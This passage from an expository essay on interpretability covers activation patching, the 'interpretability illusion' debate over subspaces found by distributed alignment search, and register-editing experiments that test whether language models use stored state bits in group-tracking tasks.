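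Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, analysed an extreme case of this problem. A direction can appear to carry a feature because it combines two parts. One, which they call causally disconnected, varies with the feature but has no effect on the output. The other, which they call dormant, could affect the output but stays constant on ordinary inputs. Patching a coordinate along the sum of the two parts transfers the variation in the disconnected part to the dormant part, which changes the output.

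Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Let v be the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component. The coordinate along v is 0.71 for an input of 1 and 3.54 for an input of 5. Setting this coordinate to 3.54 when the input is 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network gives the same output as it would for an input of 5, although h₃ is still 1.

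An erase-and-rescue experiment on this network would look perfect. Erasing the coordinate along v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is zero for every x. Adding αv then gives

y = √2 · α

The response is a straight line, reverses with the sign of α, and occurs at natural vector sizes. Setting the coordinate to its value for an input of 1, 3 or 5 produces an output of exactly 1, 3 or 5. Yet the curve does not show that the unaltered network never sends a signal through h₂.

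### From the toy network to GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence mentions two people, repeats one of their names and breaks off where the other name belongs. For example, the right answer after "Anna and Tom were at home, and Tom gave the keys to" is "Anna". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

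They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position. DAS optimises a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output, and it found one inside the layer 8 MLP. The illusion is likely to occur in an MLP because the hidden activations reach the rest of the network only through one matrix, the down-projection. In GPT-2 Small this matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on anything later, though many of them can still vary with the input.

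One proposed check splits the direction into a part that the down-projection maps to zero and a remainder that it passes on. If the direction really carries the information, patching along the remainder alone should work about as well. If the effect largely disappears, the variation along the direction was coming from the part mapped to zero. A second check compares how much ordinary states vary along each part.

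They also found a direction in the residual stream for the same position information, and further experiments confirmed its role in the model's computation. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. This is reassuring for rescues, which usually take place there. Every later layer reads the residual stream, and few of its directions go completely unread. But some directions can have much weaker effects than others, so a milder version of the problem is still possible.

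### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, dispute both the theory and the evidence in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They also object to the word "illusion". The states that a network produces vary along many directions, which can include directions that the next matrix ignores. A faithful representation can therefore have a large ignored part. In their view, the directions that DAS finds reflect how the network distributes information across its units.

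They support this by applying the proposed check to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the value from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1 gives an output of 5 along the whole direction but only 1.8 along the remainder. The check would therefore reject the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

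The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the vector. The remainder has length 0.45, and the patching formula multiplies by this length twice, once when reading the coordinate and once when writing it, which shrinks the effect to a fifth. If the remainder is scaled to length 1, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the shortfall disappears. This contradicts a footnote in which Wu and colleagues claim that scaling the parts to length 1 would make the shortfall larger.

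But the scaled check does not support the original argument, because the illusory direction v passes it too. The toy network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, so the remainders of h₃ and v point the same way and become identical when scaled to length 1. Without scaling, the check wrongly ranks the illusory direction (2.6) above the genuine one (1.8). The toy network is too small for either form of the check to work, but a real MLP writes to hundreds of output dimensions, so the remainders of different directions can differ and the check can distinguish them.

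Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy example are artificial. Rotating the hidden layer makes v the genuine carrier and turns the other directions into a disconnected, dormant pair, without changing what the network computes. They also accept that an MLP can equivalently be described as containing two directions that both carry the feature and normally cancel. But they find such pairs implausible, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain one, and they doubt that models learn so many useless representations.

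Wu and colleagues point out that the patch seldom changed the answer. The directions found in the MLP layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and compare it with accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had scored the patch by how much of the right name's margin it removed. The average margin on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so a patch could remove half of it and still leave the right name ahead by nearly 6 to 1.

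Both sides of the disagreement over the word "illusion" accept that patching along a direction can change the output even when the unaltered model sends no net signal along it. For a rescue, this point matters more than the disagreement. Claiming that the model *uses* the direction therefore requires evidence about the unaltered model as well as a successful intervention. This evidence is most important when the vector was built by optimising the output.

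### A changing frequency or a changing value?

As the dose grows, one answer may become more frequent, or the value that the model acts on may change, and a plot of the margin doesn't show which. Suppose a model keeps track of the day of the week and the experimenter pushes its state from Monday towards Thursday. If the vector only promotes the word "Thursday", the model gives that answer more often as the dose grows, and no other day becomes more common. If the vector shifts the stored day, the model should answer "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday" at intermediate doses.

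A fixed push on the logits can also produce the ordered sequence, even though the sequence looks like much better evidence of a code. Suppose the four days start with logits of 0, −1, −4 and −9, and each unit of dose adds 0, 1, 2 and 3 to them. Monday has the highest logit up to a dose of 1, Tuesday from 1 to 3, Wednesday from 3 to 5, and Thursday after that. The vector shifts each word's logit at a constant rate without changing any stored day. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has the same mechanism, and most words' probabilities in it rise and then fall.

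A real code can also give a disorderly response. Experimenters usually increase the dose along a straight line, but the natural states may lie on a curve. For example, cyclic quantities such as days and months, which were studied in earlier work cited by Shih and colleagues, could lie on a circle. Suppose the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each day's logit is 5 times the inner product of the state with that day's direction. At Monday's point, the model gives Monday a probability of 76%.

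Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the state is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The model gives Tuesday and Wednesday 29% each, and the other five days share 42%. Halfway along the arc, it gives Tuesday and Wednesday 48% each, and the others share about 3%. At full dose, both paths end at the same point and the model answers Thursday. Before that, the straight path mostly makes the model uncertain, producing a mixture of answers that no natural state gives, while the curved path moves its answer from one day to the next.

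A straight-line sweep can therefore mislead in two ways. A vector that just makes certain tokens more likely can produce a response that looks like an ordered scale. If the model does use an ordered scale but represents it along a curve, a straight path can leave that curve, and the response can then look like growing confusion. An experimenter who asks the model only one question can't rule out either error.

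### Writing a value that the next step has to use

Shih and colleagues avoided this limitation by building a task in which the same stored value leads to different answers. Their model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, the groups Q₈ and D₈. Both have eight states and the same visible part but update the hidden bit differently.

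The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned to write out the running states. At the token where the hidden bit had just appeared in the text, the researchers changed the layer 12 hidden state as if the bit had its other value, but left the written token the same. The edit is the projected difference between average states described in the section on natural size. It acts within a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, and has no coefficient to tune. They then measured which hidden bit the model predicted after the next move.

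They scored only cases where the edited and original states lead to different next bits, so an edit that does nothing scores close to zero. The model's prediction matched the edited state in 80% of these cases for Q₈ and 91% for D₈. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in directions at right angles to the register, scored about 2%. Replacing the whole hidden state with the average for the edited value worked no better than the 16-dimensional edit.

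A high score could still come from a vector that pushes the model towards one particular bit. The move-swap test checks for this by keeping the edited state and changing the move that follows, in cases where the two moves should lead to different bits. The gap is the rate at which the model's bit matches the actual move minus the rate at which it matches the alternative. A fixed push would give the same bit after both moves, so the average gap would be zero. The observed gaps were 0.57 and 0.68. Since there are only two possible bits, the model's bit matched the actual move about 79% and 84% of the time.

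Alternatively, the inserted state may already contain the next answer. To test this, they took the state from a real example whose next bit differed from the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for Q₈ and 90% for D₈, and otherwise gave the example's bit.

These results are stronger evidence than a smooth curve. A curve for one question shows only how strongly the vector favours one answer over another, and a fixed push towards that answer can produce the same curve if its slope is right. When the next operation changes, the same vector has to produce a different answer, which the experimenter can predict before running the model. A vector for France that restores "Paris" could just be promoting that word. But if the same vector at the same dose also restores "French" when the question is about language and "euro" when it is about currency, later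 layers must be combining it with the question.

The experiment also shows that a probe can read a bit that the model doesn't use. The hidden bit is the literal token at the edited position, so a probe reads it there with 100% accuracy in every model. Only the model trained to write out its states used the edited value. In the original pretrained model, and in one fine-tuned only on final answers, the same edit left the next bit at chance. The result also held in Mistral-7B, with scores of 93% and 94%.

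Even a direction with a large natural difference can be the wrong one. For Q₈, a single direction was enough for the full effect. For D₈, the direction in which the states differed most failed on its own and pushed the model away from the predicted answer, but adding one more direction restored the effect. A researcher who tested only the direction of largest difference would have concluded that the content was somewhere else.

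### What later use leaves open

A later operation can also act on a value that arrives by an unusual route. If another network received the toy example's output, it would treat the patched 5 like any other 5, whether the signal came through h₂ or h₃. The register is less open to this objection because its directions come from natural differences between states, not from optimising the output, so ordinary states vary along them.

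It is less clear how much the unedited model relies on the register. Shih and colleagues masked individual attention connections to find which ones carry the edit's effect. For Q₈, one connection in layer 22 accounted for about 94% of it. With that connection masked and no edit, the model still predicted the right next bit in 82% of cases on one set of data and 79% on another. They treat this as a sign that masking does not damage the model in general. It also means that the model can often find the next bit without that connection, perhaps by working it out from the moves.

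The edit also worked less consistently when the model wrote its own trace instead of receiving a correct one. Agreement fell to 66% for Q₈, below the preset 70% threshold, and stayed at 90% for D₈. These figures include only runs in which the model's trace was correct up to the edited token (46% of runs for Q₈ and 77% for D₈).

Different edits can produce similar behaviour. For example, Shih and colleagues built a function vector for the same Q₈ task by taking five attention heads, subtracting their average outputs for one value of the bit from those for the other, and multiplying the result by eight. The vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the register edit. It was 2.19 times as long and lay mostly outside the register, as the section on natural size described. They conclude that the vector is not a direct write to the register, although they allow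 that later layers might convert it into one.

A simpler possible explanation is that the part of the function vector inside the register accounts for much of its success, and the rest contributes little. The two updates had a median cosine of 0.254, so the function vector's component along the register edit was about 0.254 × 2.19, or 0.56 times as long as the edit. The edit moves the state from the average for one bit to the average for the other, so half of that distance is enough if the model switches near the midpoint. Removing the part inside the register and repeating the test would show whether this explanation is right. If the remainder still worked, the move-swap test could show whether it supplies a state in some other form or only favours one bit.
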